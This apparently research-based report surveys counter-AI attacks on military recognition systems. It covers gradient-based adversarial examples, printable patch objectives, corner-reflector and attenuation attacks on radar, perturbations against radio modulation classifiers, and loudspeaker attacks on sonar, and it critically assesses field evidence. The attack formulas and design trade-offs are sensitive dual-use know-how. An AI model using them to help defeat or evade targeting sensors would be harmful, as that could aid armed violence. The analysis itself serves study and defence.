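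Detectors trained mainly on ground-level pictures can fail on aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five such detectors, which accept written descriptions of what to look for, on 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories of object. The best of them found 25 per cent of the objects, and 69 per cent of its detections were false. The long list of categories was part of the problem. One detector found 218 objects when it had to consider all 80 categories, and 3,409 when it was given only those present in each image. A military user cannot supply that shorter list, because the purpose of the search is to find out what is there. However, these were fairly small detectors with no aerial training, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest current models, or ones adapted for drones, would perform.

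Training on more radar data did not solve the problem either. Shaya repeated the MSTAR test with SARATR-X, a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79 per cent, six points more than the network first trained on photographs. This means it relied even more on the terrain, which its ordinary test score did not show.

The most encouraging evidence is that a second model can catch a detector's false alarms. In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) recorded 15 video-game clips in which a detector had mistaken trucks and excavators for tanks, then had four small vision-language models check the images. Two models rejected all 15 errors, and the others rejected 14 and 12. In the earlier example with 1 tank among 1,000 objects, a check that removed 80 per cent of the false alarms and kept every tank would raise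 the share of correct alarms from 8 to 31 per cent. But the 15 clips contained no real tanks, so the test did not measure how many tanks such a check would reject. In a separate test, one of the models misclassified 60 per cent of the intact vehicles as destroyed.

### From accident to enemy action

No enemy caused the failures described so far. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including how the system classified targets and the rules for firing. The failures caused by snow in Ukraine were also accidental, even if the snow helped the Russians. Such failures become counter-AI when an opponent changes the conditions deliberately, or waits for them to change and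 exploits the failure.

US Marines evaded a system for detecting people in a test under Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) retells the story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight who took part. The story gives no date, but DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests of the programme with Marines that year. This is one anecdote about an early system, and a human guard would probably have caught the pair in the box, who were giggling audibly. Still, the Marines found these methods in only a day, by trying things that people approaching a camera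 seldom do.

An enemy could cause each kind of shift deliberately. Loose panels, netting or stripes can change a vehicle's appearance, and parking it on an unusual surface changes the background that the model may be relying on. Moving most of the tanks elsewhere changes how often they appear. In the worked example, cutting the tanks from 1 in 100 objects to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share of alarms that are correct from 48 to 8 per cent, even with the same software and no disguised vehicles. The enemy can also use improvised vehicles of a type that the model has no label for.

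These methods require only a fair guess about what the model's training data lack, whereas a computed pattern requires a copy of the model. They are also less certain, because the guess may be wrong and success may not last. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), expects any particular paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life" before the other side retrains its models. That is a reason to save a new appearance for the first days of a war, when the other side would have no pictures of it to train on. Both sides in the Second World War similarly held back radar foil until 1943.

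## How adversarial examples work against cameras, radar, sonar and radio

Computed attacks use the same mathematics as training. A training program adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers giving how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the input instead. This gradient gives how much the loss would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, and the attacker changes the pixels to increase the loss.

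The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here *x* is the original input, *f*(*x*) is the model's output, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so each entry of the input changes by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction increases the loss.

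### Why small changes add up

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this works. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and classifies a picture as a truck when the total is above zero. A picture of a truck scores 0.6. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0 to −0.4, and the model no longer classifies the picture as a truck.

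If the attacker instead moved each input up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. Adding more inputs of the same weight widens the gap, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. A picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 inputs. A model can therefore work well under ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker arranges noise of the same strength.

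Neural networks behave roughly like linear models when the changes to their input are small. A single large step may still fail to fool the network, so stronger methods take many small ones. *Projected gradient descent* recalculates the gradient after each step and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The Carlini and Wagner method, which *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) also describes, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

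These methods assume that the attacker can edit the numbers that enter the model. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) calls this logical access, as opposed to physical access, where the attacker can change only what the sensor picks up. An army facing an enemy drone normally has only physical access. In an early test, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a classifier still got a large fraction of altered images wrong after they had passed through a phone camera, which suggested that physical access might be enough. But the test altered the whole picture, whereas a truck crew can alter only the truck and perhaps the ground beside it.

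### What a patch attack minimises

An adversarial patch is a printable pattern that an attacker computes to mislead a vision model and places on or near an object. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a pattern that an attacker could compute without knowing the scene, the lighting or the camera angle.

Against a detector, which has to find objects as well as label them, the attacker usually looks for the pattern *P* that makes this total as small as possible:

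average over views of *s*(*P*, view) + *a* · *C*(*P*) + *b* · *R*(*P*)

The term *s* is the detector's score for the object carrying the pattern. *C* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and it grows with the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable one. *R* penalises fine detail by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Fine detail blurs in printing and at long range, so a pattern that relied on it would stop working. The constants *a* and *b* set how far the attacker will compromise on the detection score to get a pattern that survives printing.

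At each step, the program pastes the current pattern onto training pictures at random sizes, angles and brightnesses. It then runs the detector and adjusts the pattern to reduce the total. The resulting pattern is a compromise, usually weaker in any one view than a pattern computed for that view alone.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, point out that a pattern that works well on average may still fail badly at certain angles or in certain light. Their method searches for the worst combinations of angle, distance and lighting and concentrates the computation on those. Such failures matter for a truck under a drone, because the drone sees it from many positions and may need only a few good views.

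*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, avoids both penalties by limiting the pattern to a fixed set of camouflage colours and letting the program adjust only the positions of straight-edged blotches. The researchers measured the effect by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places them badly. On the clothes of computer-generated people, average precision was 0.59 to 0.70 with random blotches and 0.26 to 0.29 with computed ones in the same colours. When the researchers pasted the pattern onto photographs of people as a patch, the computed version lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than a random one.

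The computed patterns had more effect than random blotches, so the computation added something beyond ordinary camouflage. But recolouring the same shapes removed most of this extra effect, and fading or mud might do the same. The researchers did not print any of the patterns.

### Why attacks transfer

The linear example also helps explain transfer. Suppose the attacker cannot see the target model and computes the changes from a stand-in. If the two models' weights have the same sign on 850 of the 1,000 inputs, then 850 changes lower the target's score and 150 raise it. The score still falls by a net 0.7, from 0.6 to −0.1. If the signs agree on only 600 inputs, the score falls by only 0.2 and the attack fails.

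Models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to learn similar regularities, so their gradients often agree more than chance would predict. An attacker can also compute one pattern against several models at once, as *Adversarial Patch* did, to favour changes that work on all of them.

How well a pattern computed on one detector works against others varies a great deal. The Fraunhofer researchers computed their patterns on one version of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and tried them on others. Average precision fell by a mean of 0.37, with falls ranging from 0.18 on the most resistant version to 0.51 on the least. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing patterns intended to hide people from drones. In digital tests, a pattern computed on one detector hid the wearer from it 93 per cent of the time, and from seven other detectors between 40 and 96 per cent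 of the time. A pattern computed on a different detector hid the wearer from that detector 67 per cent of the time, and from others as little as 14 per cent of the time. Some older patterns hid the wearer from one recent detector only about 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker without access to the enemy's model would not know in advance how well a pattern would work against it.

### Radar: changing echoes instead of pixels

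An attacker cannot set the pixels of a SAR image directly, because the radar builds the image from echoes. The radar that produced the MSTAR images works at 9.6 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, at which the colour of ordinary paint makes almost no difference. Shape, material and position determine the echo. To change the image, the attacker must add echoes, weaken them or transmit false ones. Some digital attacks on SAR make changes that no echo could produce, such as placing bright points in a vehicle's radar shadow.

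The usual tool for adding an echo is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles to each other. A radar wave bounces off the plates and returns towards the radar, so a small reflector can look very bright. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would be and could point the reflectors straight at it. In *SAIPAS* (2025, revised 2026), Lemeire, Law and colleagues dropped this assumption and looked for one arrangement that would work from any direction.

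The researchers used four reflectors with 30-centimetre plates, on and around the vehicle. Each gives a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four facing different ways cover every direction. For each candidate arrangement, a program calculated the reflectors' echoes and applied a real radar's processing steps to them. It then added the result to MSTAR pictures of the vehicle and measured the recognition model's loss. The program searched for better arrangements with a genetic algorithm rather than by following a gradient. The algorithm keeps the better arrangements, combines them and makes random changes. The researchers ran a separate search for each of the ten vehicle types, using views about 10° apart, and tested the arrangements on the remaining views.

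| Simulated arrangement | Share of previously correct labels that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, computed positions | 69.1% |
| Four reflectors, random positions | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, computed positions | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors, computed positions | 82.2% |
| One reflector, radar direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, radar direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

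Randomly arranged reflectors also put a bright spot in nearly every view but rarely changed the label, so the computed positions account for most of the effect. Reflectors arranged to fool one network also fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9 per cent of the time, although the attack transferred less often between other pairs of networks. All of the networks had trained on MSTAR, which would make transfer easier than against an enemy's model whose training data was secret.

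This study tested the attack only in simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues say the same of all tests of such attacks on SAR recognition. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The attacker also has to know the radar's specifications, place each reflector precisely, and realign them all if the vehicle moves. Even if the attack works, a wrong label does not hide the vehicle. The model could choose only among ten types, nearly all of them military vehicles, so many of the "fooled" results may have been one armoured vehicle mistaken for another.

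The *Adversarial Attenuation Patch* weakens radar echoes instead of adding them. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, computed a pattern by repeated gradient steps and subtracted it from the part of a radar image that showed a ship. They tied the pattern's strength to the ship's brightness, so the ship dimmed unevenly instead of becoming an obvious black square. On 100 test images, the detector's average precision fell from about 97 to 37 out of 100. It missed 41 per cent of the ships, up from 4 per cent, and false alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image.

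The best of three older patch methods reduced average precision only to 64. The comparison favours the new method because Zhang and colleagues placed their own patch directly on the ships and the older patches at random. They also report no test of dimming the ships evenly by the same amount, so it is unclear how much of their patch's effect came from the computed pattern and how much from making the ships fainter.

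This test was digital and used no transmitter. The researchers suggest that a jammer could produce the same picture by sending signals that combine with the ship's echoes. That would be difficult, because weakening an echo this way requires the two waves to cancel. If the jamming wave is as strong as the echo but a sixth of a wavelength out of place, the combined signal is as strong as the echo alone. For a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, that error is half a centimetre. Ordinary noise jamming needs no such precision, but it alerts the radar's operators to the jamming.

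### Radio: fooling a modulation classifier

A radio transmitter carries data by varying the strength, frequency or phase of a wave, using a scheme called *modulation*. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short stretch of signal. This can help an eavesdropper decode the signal or work out what sort of equipment sent it. Some jammers also use a classifier, and transmit only when they detect the right kind of signal. The equipment can be simple. *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR* (Padhya, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reached 93 per cent accuracy and also identified live signals from an FM transmitter the team had built.

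In radio, the side that wants to hide controls the transmitter and can add a small disturbance to its own signal. The disturbance must be small enough for the friendly receiver to decode the message, but it does not have to escape human notice because people seldom inspect raw radio signals.

The channel, meaning everything that happens to the signal between transmitter and receiver, makes the attack harder. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses a channel model that simplifies to *x* = *h* · *s* + *z*, where *s* is the transmitted signal, *x* is the received signal, *z* is noise, and *h* changes the signal's strength and phase. If the sender adds a disturbance *δ*, the enemy receives *h* · (*s* + *δ*) + *z*. The noise and the phase change both move the signal away from the point at which the sender calculated the gradient.

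If *δ* comes from a separate transmitter, it travels by a different path, and the received signal is *h*₁ · *s* + *h*₂ · *δ* + *z*. The two parts can arrive out of phase. Against a linear classifier, a phase error of *φ* multiplies the attack's effect by cos *φ*. An error of 60° halves the effect, and 90° removes it.

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues tested such attacks with real radios, with US Navy funding. Computing a new disturbance for every stretch of signal is too slow for a radio that handles millions of samples a second, so they also computed universal disturbances in advance, which a transmitter can add to whatever it is sending. Both kinds greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy in digital tests, while random noise of the same strength had little effect. Enough simulated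 channel noise cancelled the universal attack completely, but the slower signal-by-signal attack still worked when the noise was as strong as the disturbance.

The researchers then sent the signals between two radios 4 to 16 feet (about 1 to 5 metres) apart. Crossing 4 feet of air lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on ordinary signals and 3.7 on attacked ones, so the air did not undo the attack. They report that the attack also worked from a separate transmitter. But a cable kept the two radios' clocks in step, and an enemy receiver would have no such cable. The attacker in these tests also had full knowledge of the classifier.

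An eavesdropper can make the attack harder by training its classifier on noisy signals. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) found in simulations that such classifiers resisted the disturbances better than those trained on clean signals. Simulation remains common in newer work, such as *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), which used mathematical models of five kinds of channel.

### Sonar: a loudspeaker beside the submarine

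Passive sonar listens for the noise of engines, propellers and machinery. Software often turns the sound into a spectrogram, an image that plots frequency against time and shows the strength of the sound as brightness. Developers can then use networks designed for images, but the sonar system will have the same weaknesses as those networks. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) notes that such a network usually gives only a label and a confidence, not the features of the sound that led to them. A sonar operator would find it hard to check the answer.

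In *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology attacked four neural networks that identify ships by their sound. The attacks cut accuracy from over 90 per cent to under 25 on one collection of real ship recordings, and from 78 per cent to under 20 on another. The original sounds were roughly 25 to 300 times as powerful as the changes made to them. Networks that used a more compressed description of the sound resisted weak attacks better.

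The researchers changed the spectrograms directly and did not play any sounds in water. An altered spectrogram may not match any sound a loudspeaker could produce. The reported accuracy without an attack may also be too high, because the researchers cut long recordings into five-second pieces before dividing them between training and testing, so pieces of one recording could end up in both sets.

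Bassett and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, came closer to a physical attack by modelling how sound travels through the water. In their scenario, a loudspeaker about 8 metres from a submarine plays a sound that mixes with the submarine's noise on the way to a detector almost 80 metres away. Sound waves in their model add together, so the program could calculate once how the loudspeaker's signal would reach the detector and reuse the result. It then adjusted the signal in gradient steps, keeping it within the frequencies that a loudspeaker could produce.

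Without the loudspeaker, three networks were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. With it, two were always wrong and the third was right once in 800 attempts. In one example, a sound with a tenth of the amplitude of the submarine's sound reduced the network's confidence that a submarine was present from 99 to 0.01 per cent.

This was also just a simple simulation. The "submarine" was a pure tone of 400 hertz or lower, harmless sources were higher tones, and the water had no surface or seabed to reflect sound. The program had exact information about the network and every position, and it computed a separate signal for each test sample. A real submarine's crew would seldom know where the detector was. At 260 hertz the wavelength is about 6 metres, so a position error of a few metres would change how the two sounds combined. The sea also distorts sound. *Machine Learning for the Internet of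 Underwater Things* (2026) describes temperature layers that bend its path, and bubbles in ships' wakes that create acoustic shadows and false targets.

Active sonar, which sends out pulses and builds pictures from the echoes, has received less attention. *ROSAR* (2024) found little research on attacks against sonar images, especially with patches. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) lists few attacks, one of which bases its changes on a standard model of how rough surfaces reflect.

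### The four sensors compared

| Sensor | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Plainer alternatives | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The surface of the object, in all the views the camera may have | A similar model may be enough, with very uneven results | Nets, smoke, covers, trees | Printed patterns outdoors |
| SAR | Reflectors placed precisely, or a transmitter matched to the echoes | A similar model, and the radar's specifications | Scattering nets, dummy vehicles, noise jamming | Simulation |
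| Radio | A disturbance added to the attacker's own signal | The full model, in Sandler's tests | Lower power, directional antennas, an unfamiliar modulation, silence | Laboratory radios up to about 5 metres apart |
| Sonar | A loudspeaker in the right place, and a good prediction of how sound travels | The full model and all positions, in Bassett's simulation | Quieter machinery, sheltering under a temperature layer, noise-making decoys | Simulation |

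Radio gives the attacker the most physical control, since the attacker already produces the signal that the enemy will classify. Simpler ways to avoid classification also have the greatest drawbacks in radio. Silence stops the message, and noise strong enough to jam an eavesdropper may also drown out the signal at the friendly receiver. A small computed disturbance could let the message through while making the signal harder for the enemy to classify.

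For the other three sensors, there is less reason to compute an attack. A parked truck loses little by sitting under a thick net, and a submarine gains more from being quieter than from adding a carefully chosen sound. A computed pattern makes more sense when the vehicle has to keep moving, or when a cover would attract a human operator's attention. The enemy may still install a new model that the pattern does not fool, whereas a net that blocks the camera's view works whatever model is installed.

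## Whether laboratory attacks work on the battlefield

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, gave detailed reasons to doubt that computed attacks would matter much in war. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages, and asked whether the enemy could hide from the software that sorts the results. They excluded attacks that alter images inside American computers, because an enemy with that access could do worse damage. They tested ways of hiding but not decoys.

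### RAND's three experiments

The camera experiment used a Jeep, a drone and three detectors trained on different sets of overhead pictures. The researchers had full knowledge of the detectors, which is the best case for an attacker. When they pasted computed patches into image files, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. They then attached printed patches to the Jeep and filmed it driving through high desert, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Without patches, the detectors located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labelled it a building. The patches interfered with the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), but the patches stopped working above that height. In Zhang and colleagues' examples from 100 feet, the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which would still have sent an operator to the right place. They published no detection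 rates for the outdoor footage, so the size of the effect at low altitude is unknown.

The radar experiment was a simulation. The researchers put MSTAR vehicles into larger radar scenes and trained a detector to find them and identify their types. Its mean average precision, a detection score averaged over the types of vehicle, was 57 per cent. Adding the echo of a one-foot corner reflector to the middle of each vehicle cut the score to 32 per cent, while reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors restored the score to 56 per cent.

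This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retrained detector faced the same kind of reflector in the same position. An enemy could move the reflector or use several, as Lemeire and colleagues did in their simulation. But a reflector creates a bright spot. Simple software can find that spot, and Zhang and colleagues expected it to draw an analyst's attention to the vehicle.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop a program from identifying the speaker in Mandarin voice recordings. They compared a computed disturbance, too faint for a listener to notice, with three crude changes.

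| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed disturbance | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude changes beat the computed one, but the comparison was unfair to the computed change. Its designers had built it to make a transcription program write down the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. It could fool a transcription program every time as a digital file, but it failed once the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on voice software might soon become more practical. They cited one designed for speaker recognition that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, though researchers usually run such tests with the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

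### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even an excellent patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle in video. If the patch works in 99 per cent of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame in 100, or once every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second. They considered that enough for good software to track the vehicle. They assumed the 99 per cent figure rather than measuring it, and also assumed that errors in successive frames are independent.

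That second assumption is doubtful, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the vehicle from almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO trained a detector on only every fifteenth frame of military video, or one every half-second, because neighbouring frames added no new information.

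Suppose the patch still works 99 per cent of the time, but the conditions that determine whether it works change only at fixed intervals.

| Time between changes | Average time between sightings | Chance of no sighting in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 second (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| Half a second | 50 seconds | 82% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 90% |

Independent errors can also favour the patch. A detection in a single frame looks much like a false alarm, so a tracking program may require several in a row. If it required three and the patch failed independently in each frame, the program would wait about nine hours on average. If each failure instead lasted half a second, the program would get 15 consecutive detections about every 50 seconds.

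The 3.3-second estimate is therefore unreliable. The general argument is stronger, because no outdoor test described here hid a vehicle anywhere near 99 per cent of the time. A patch that worked half the time, with conditions changing every half-second, would expose the vehicle about once a second.

### What the camera can resolve

The loss of effect above 100 feet has a plausible physical explanation. A camera cannot record detail much finer than the area that one pixel covers. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this with a formula:

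*ρ* = *R* · *g* / *s*

Here *R* is the number of cells along one side of the pattern, *s* is the length of that side, *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and *ρ* is the number of cells that fit along one side of a pixel. For a 2-metre patch of 256 by 256 cells seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, *ρ* is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7. Each pixel then averages a block of about 7 by 7 cells, and if half are black and half are white, the camera records grey. The whole patch covers only about 36 by 36 pixels, so any finer detail in the pattern is lost.

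For a camera pointing straight down, the ground distance each pixel covers, *g*, is the height divided by the focal length in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues used a simulated camera with a focal length of 711 pixels, so 5.6 centimetres per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. At 80 metres, the same patch would cover only 18 by 18 pixels.

An attack can weaken quickly as the camera gets higher. One simulation used a printable 2-metre decal computed to fool a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. In views from nearly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell as the camera moved away from the vertical, reaching zero beyond 60°, where a flat roof appears strongly foreshortened. These rates come from only three vehicles, with 55 to 68 views in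 each height band.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding from distant sensors would take patches at least the size of football fields, but that follows only if the lens stays the same. To recognize a truck from 25,000 feet, a detector needs enough pixels on it, and a lens that provides them also magnifies any pattern on the roof. The number of pixels on the vehicle therefore matters more than height alone. The attacker is still at a disadvantage, because a detector may recognize a vehicle's outline when the vehicle appears too small for the pattern to be clear. This may be why the detectors could still find the Jeep after the patches stopped working.

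TNO's work on range fits this explanation. In an earlier study by den Hollander and colleagues, patches meant to hide vehicles from an aerial detector became less effective with distance. Van Lier and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a faint computed pattern to the whole image after the camera recorded it. They computed the pattern from infrared video of vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it at 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The detector's mean average precision fell from 55 to 7 per cent, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

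This attack would require access to the camera or its video stream, the kind of access that RAND set aside. It does not show that paint or netting would work at those distances. Its effect also depended on the sensor. The pattern computed for daytime infrared reduced the score by only 29 per cent when the researchers applied it to ordinary video and tested it against a detector trained on that video.

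### Outdoor tests of printed patterns

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) also tested attacks outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, using real cars in Australia and patterns printed on paper. They filmed a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, both above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. One design covered much of the car's roof, and the other consisted of three long strips on the ground around the car.

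On the side street, the roof patches lowered the detector's score for the car by 66 to 80 per cent, even when the car was moving. In the car park, they lowered it by 25 to 79 per cent. If the detector reports only cars that score above 0.5, a 79 per cent reduction would hide a car that had scored 0.9 by lowering its score to about 0.2, but a 25 per cent reduction would leave the score at about 0.7, and the detector would still report the car.

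These results show that 100 feet is not a general limit, but they come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector and computed the patterns from pictures of the two test sites. Outdoors, they compared patterned cars only with plain ones, not with cars carrying a random pattern, so some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof. In their digital tests, random roof patterns lowered the scores by 29 per cent on the side street and 51 per cent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 per cent for computed ones.

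*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares similar designs. In digital tests, the strips around the car lowered the detector's score for the car by 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent. The roof patch worked better outdoors, but the paper's outdoor scores and frame counts are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom it cites in the results table, so this is not a second outdoor finding. Woo and Lee's explanation for the reversal is that a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground work only if the car stays lined up with them.

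The new digital results also show why a control is important. The detector's mean average precision was 56 per cent without a patch, 20 per cent with a random roof patch and 6 per cent with the computed one. The random patch was therefore enough to cause about 70 per cent of the fall, yet Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns.

Shrestha and colleagues compared every computed decal with an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulation, the computed decals made four detectors miss a vehicle 3 to 7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 to 5 per cent for the ordinary decals. They also found that patterns tailored to each picture, which met all their printing constraints, fooled the pixel-marking model in all 24 test pictures, while a single printable pattern for every vehicle and view fooled it in 42 per cent of them. A truck can carry only one pattern at a time, so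 demonstrations that use a new pattern for each picture exaggerate the threat.

They then printed the decal, attached it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled down to match the simulated heights. A model at one-fiftieth scale, photographed from one-fiftieth of the distance, covers the same number of pixels as the full-size vehicle. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. One attack succeeded at a closer distance, outside that range.

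The attack failed 21 times out of 21, but it may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 13.3 per cent. Higher rates are therefore unlikely, but the test could not exclude the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent for near-overhead views. The 13.3 per cent limit may also be too low, because the photographs came from only seven poses and pictures of the same pose are not independent. Counting each pose once would raise the limit to about 35 per cent.

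For *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (2026), the Chinese team of Di, Cai and colleagues instead wrapped a full-size Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with a computed pattern. They had computed the pattern for a different car and against an older detector, YOLOv3, so they had to stretch and enlarge it to fit. They took 394 photographs of the plain and wrapped car, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. For three detectors, they also reported results from simulation and from a scale model.

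| Detector | Simulation, plain → patterned | Scale model, plain → patterned | Real car, plain → wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 29% → 60% missed | 32% → 20% missed | 4% → 17% missed |
| YOLOv8 | 29% → 63% missed | 40% → 47% missed | 5% → 11% missed |
| RT-DETR | 13% → 63% missed | 33% → 63% missed | 0% → 3% missed |

The pattern had a much smaller effect on the real car than in simulation. A newer detector, YOLO11, missed the wrapped car 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the plain car. Two other detectors missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the plain one. The scale models were also a poor guide, since YOLOv5 missed the patterned model less often than the plain one, while RT-DETR missed it almost twice as often. Di and colleagues photographed the plain and wrapped cars about a week apart, so changes in light or camera position may explain some of the smaller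 differences. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car less often in the evening, about 8 per cent of the time.

The patterned car seemed harder to recognise from above. In 26 drone photographs, different detectors labelled it a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. Di and colleagues think this happened because the wheels were hidden and the patterned roof filled most of the view. They reported no miss rates for these pictures and no comparison with the plain car from above. The detectors had trained on everyday photographs, so they might have mislabelled the plain car too.

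There is less evidence than the number of papers suggests. Shrestha and colleagues cite two independent studies that also found printed attacks weaker than digital ones. One is by Hartnett, a co-author of the RAND report, and the other is Woo and Lee's, with its outdoor scores from 2021. Published successes may also be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some of them and suspected the original researchers had selected their best examples.

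### Where an attacker has better prospects

Small drones at close range should be easier to fool than distant sensors, because their images capture more of the pattern. In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, attacks became much less successful as height increased, which supports this.

The attack could still take effect too late. A drone diving at 40 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in three-quarters of a second, so if the pattern works only within that distance, the drone may already be on course to hit the truck. The pattern would be more useful if it prevented the first detection, or if the drone's software had to recognize the truck again during the dive. As the drone gets closer, wheels, windows and other parts that the pattern may not cover also become visible.

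Bright patches also stand out from the background to people watching the video, so TNO researchers have designed patterns that use only colours close to those of NATO camouflage netting. These patterns could prevent detection, reduce the detector's confidence, or make it report many false objects with low confidence. The false reports might help the attacker even when the real vehicle remains visible.

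Decoys may offer the best prospects, and RAND's experiments are not evidence against them. A full-size dummy copies a vehicle's outline, so it can remain convincing at distances where a fine pattern blurs. Repeated frames also help a decoy. Under RAND's assumption of independent errors, a dummy that fooled the detector in only one frame in 100 would produce a false report every 3.3 seconds. Unlike a hidden vehicle, which has to escape detection almost all the time, a dummy has to be convincing only long enough for someone to investigate or fire. However, Zhang and colleagues noted that a force that discovers the dummies can retrain its detector on pictures of them.

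### What would count as proof from combat

As with a strike on a dummy, video of a drone missing a patterned truck would not show what caused the miss. Video of a hit would not prove that the pattern was useless either, because the pattern might have protected other trucks. Convincing evidence would need the drone's original video and a record of which model was running, what it output for each frame, and what the operator did.

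Investigators could then test the cause by running the same model on the recorded frames, digitally replacing the pattern with the truck's normal paint, and running the model again. If it missed the patterned truck but found the plain one, the pattern would be the likely cause. They could also substitute an ordinary pattern of the same size to see whether the computed design mattered or any unusual paint would have worked as well.

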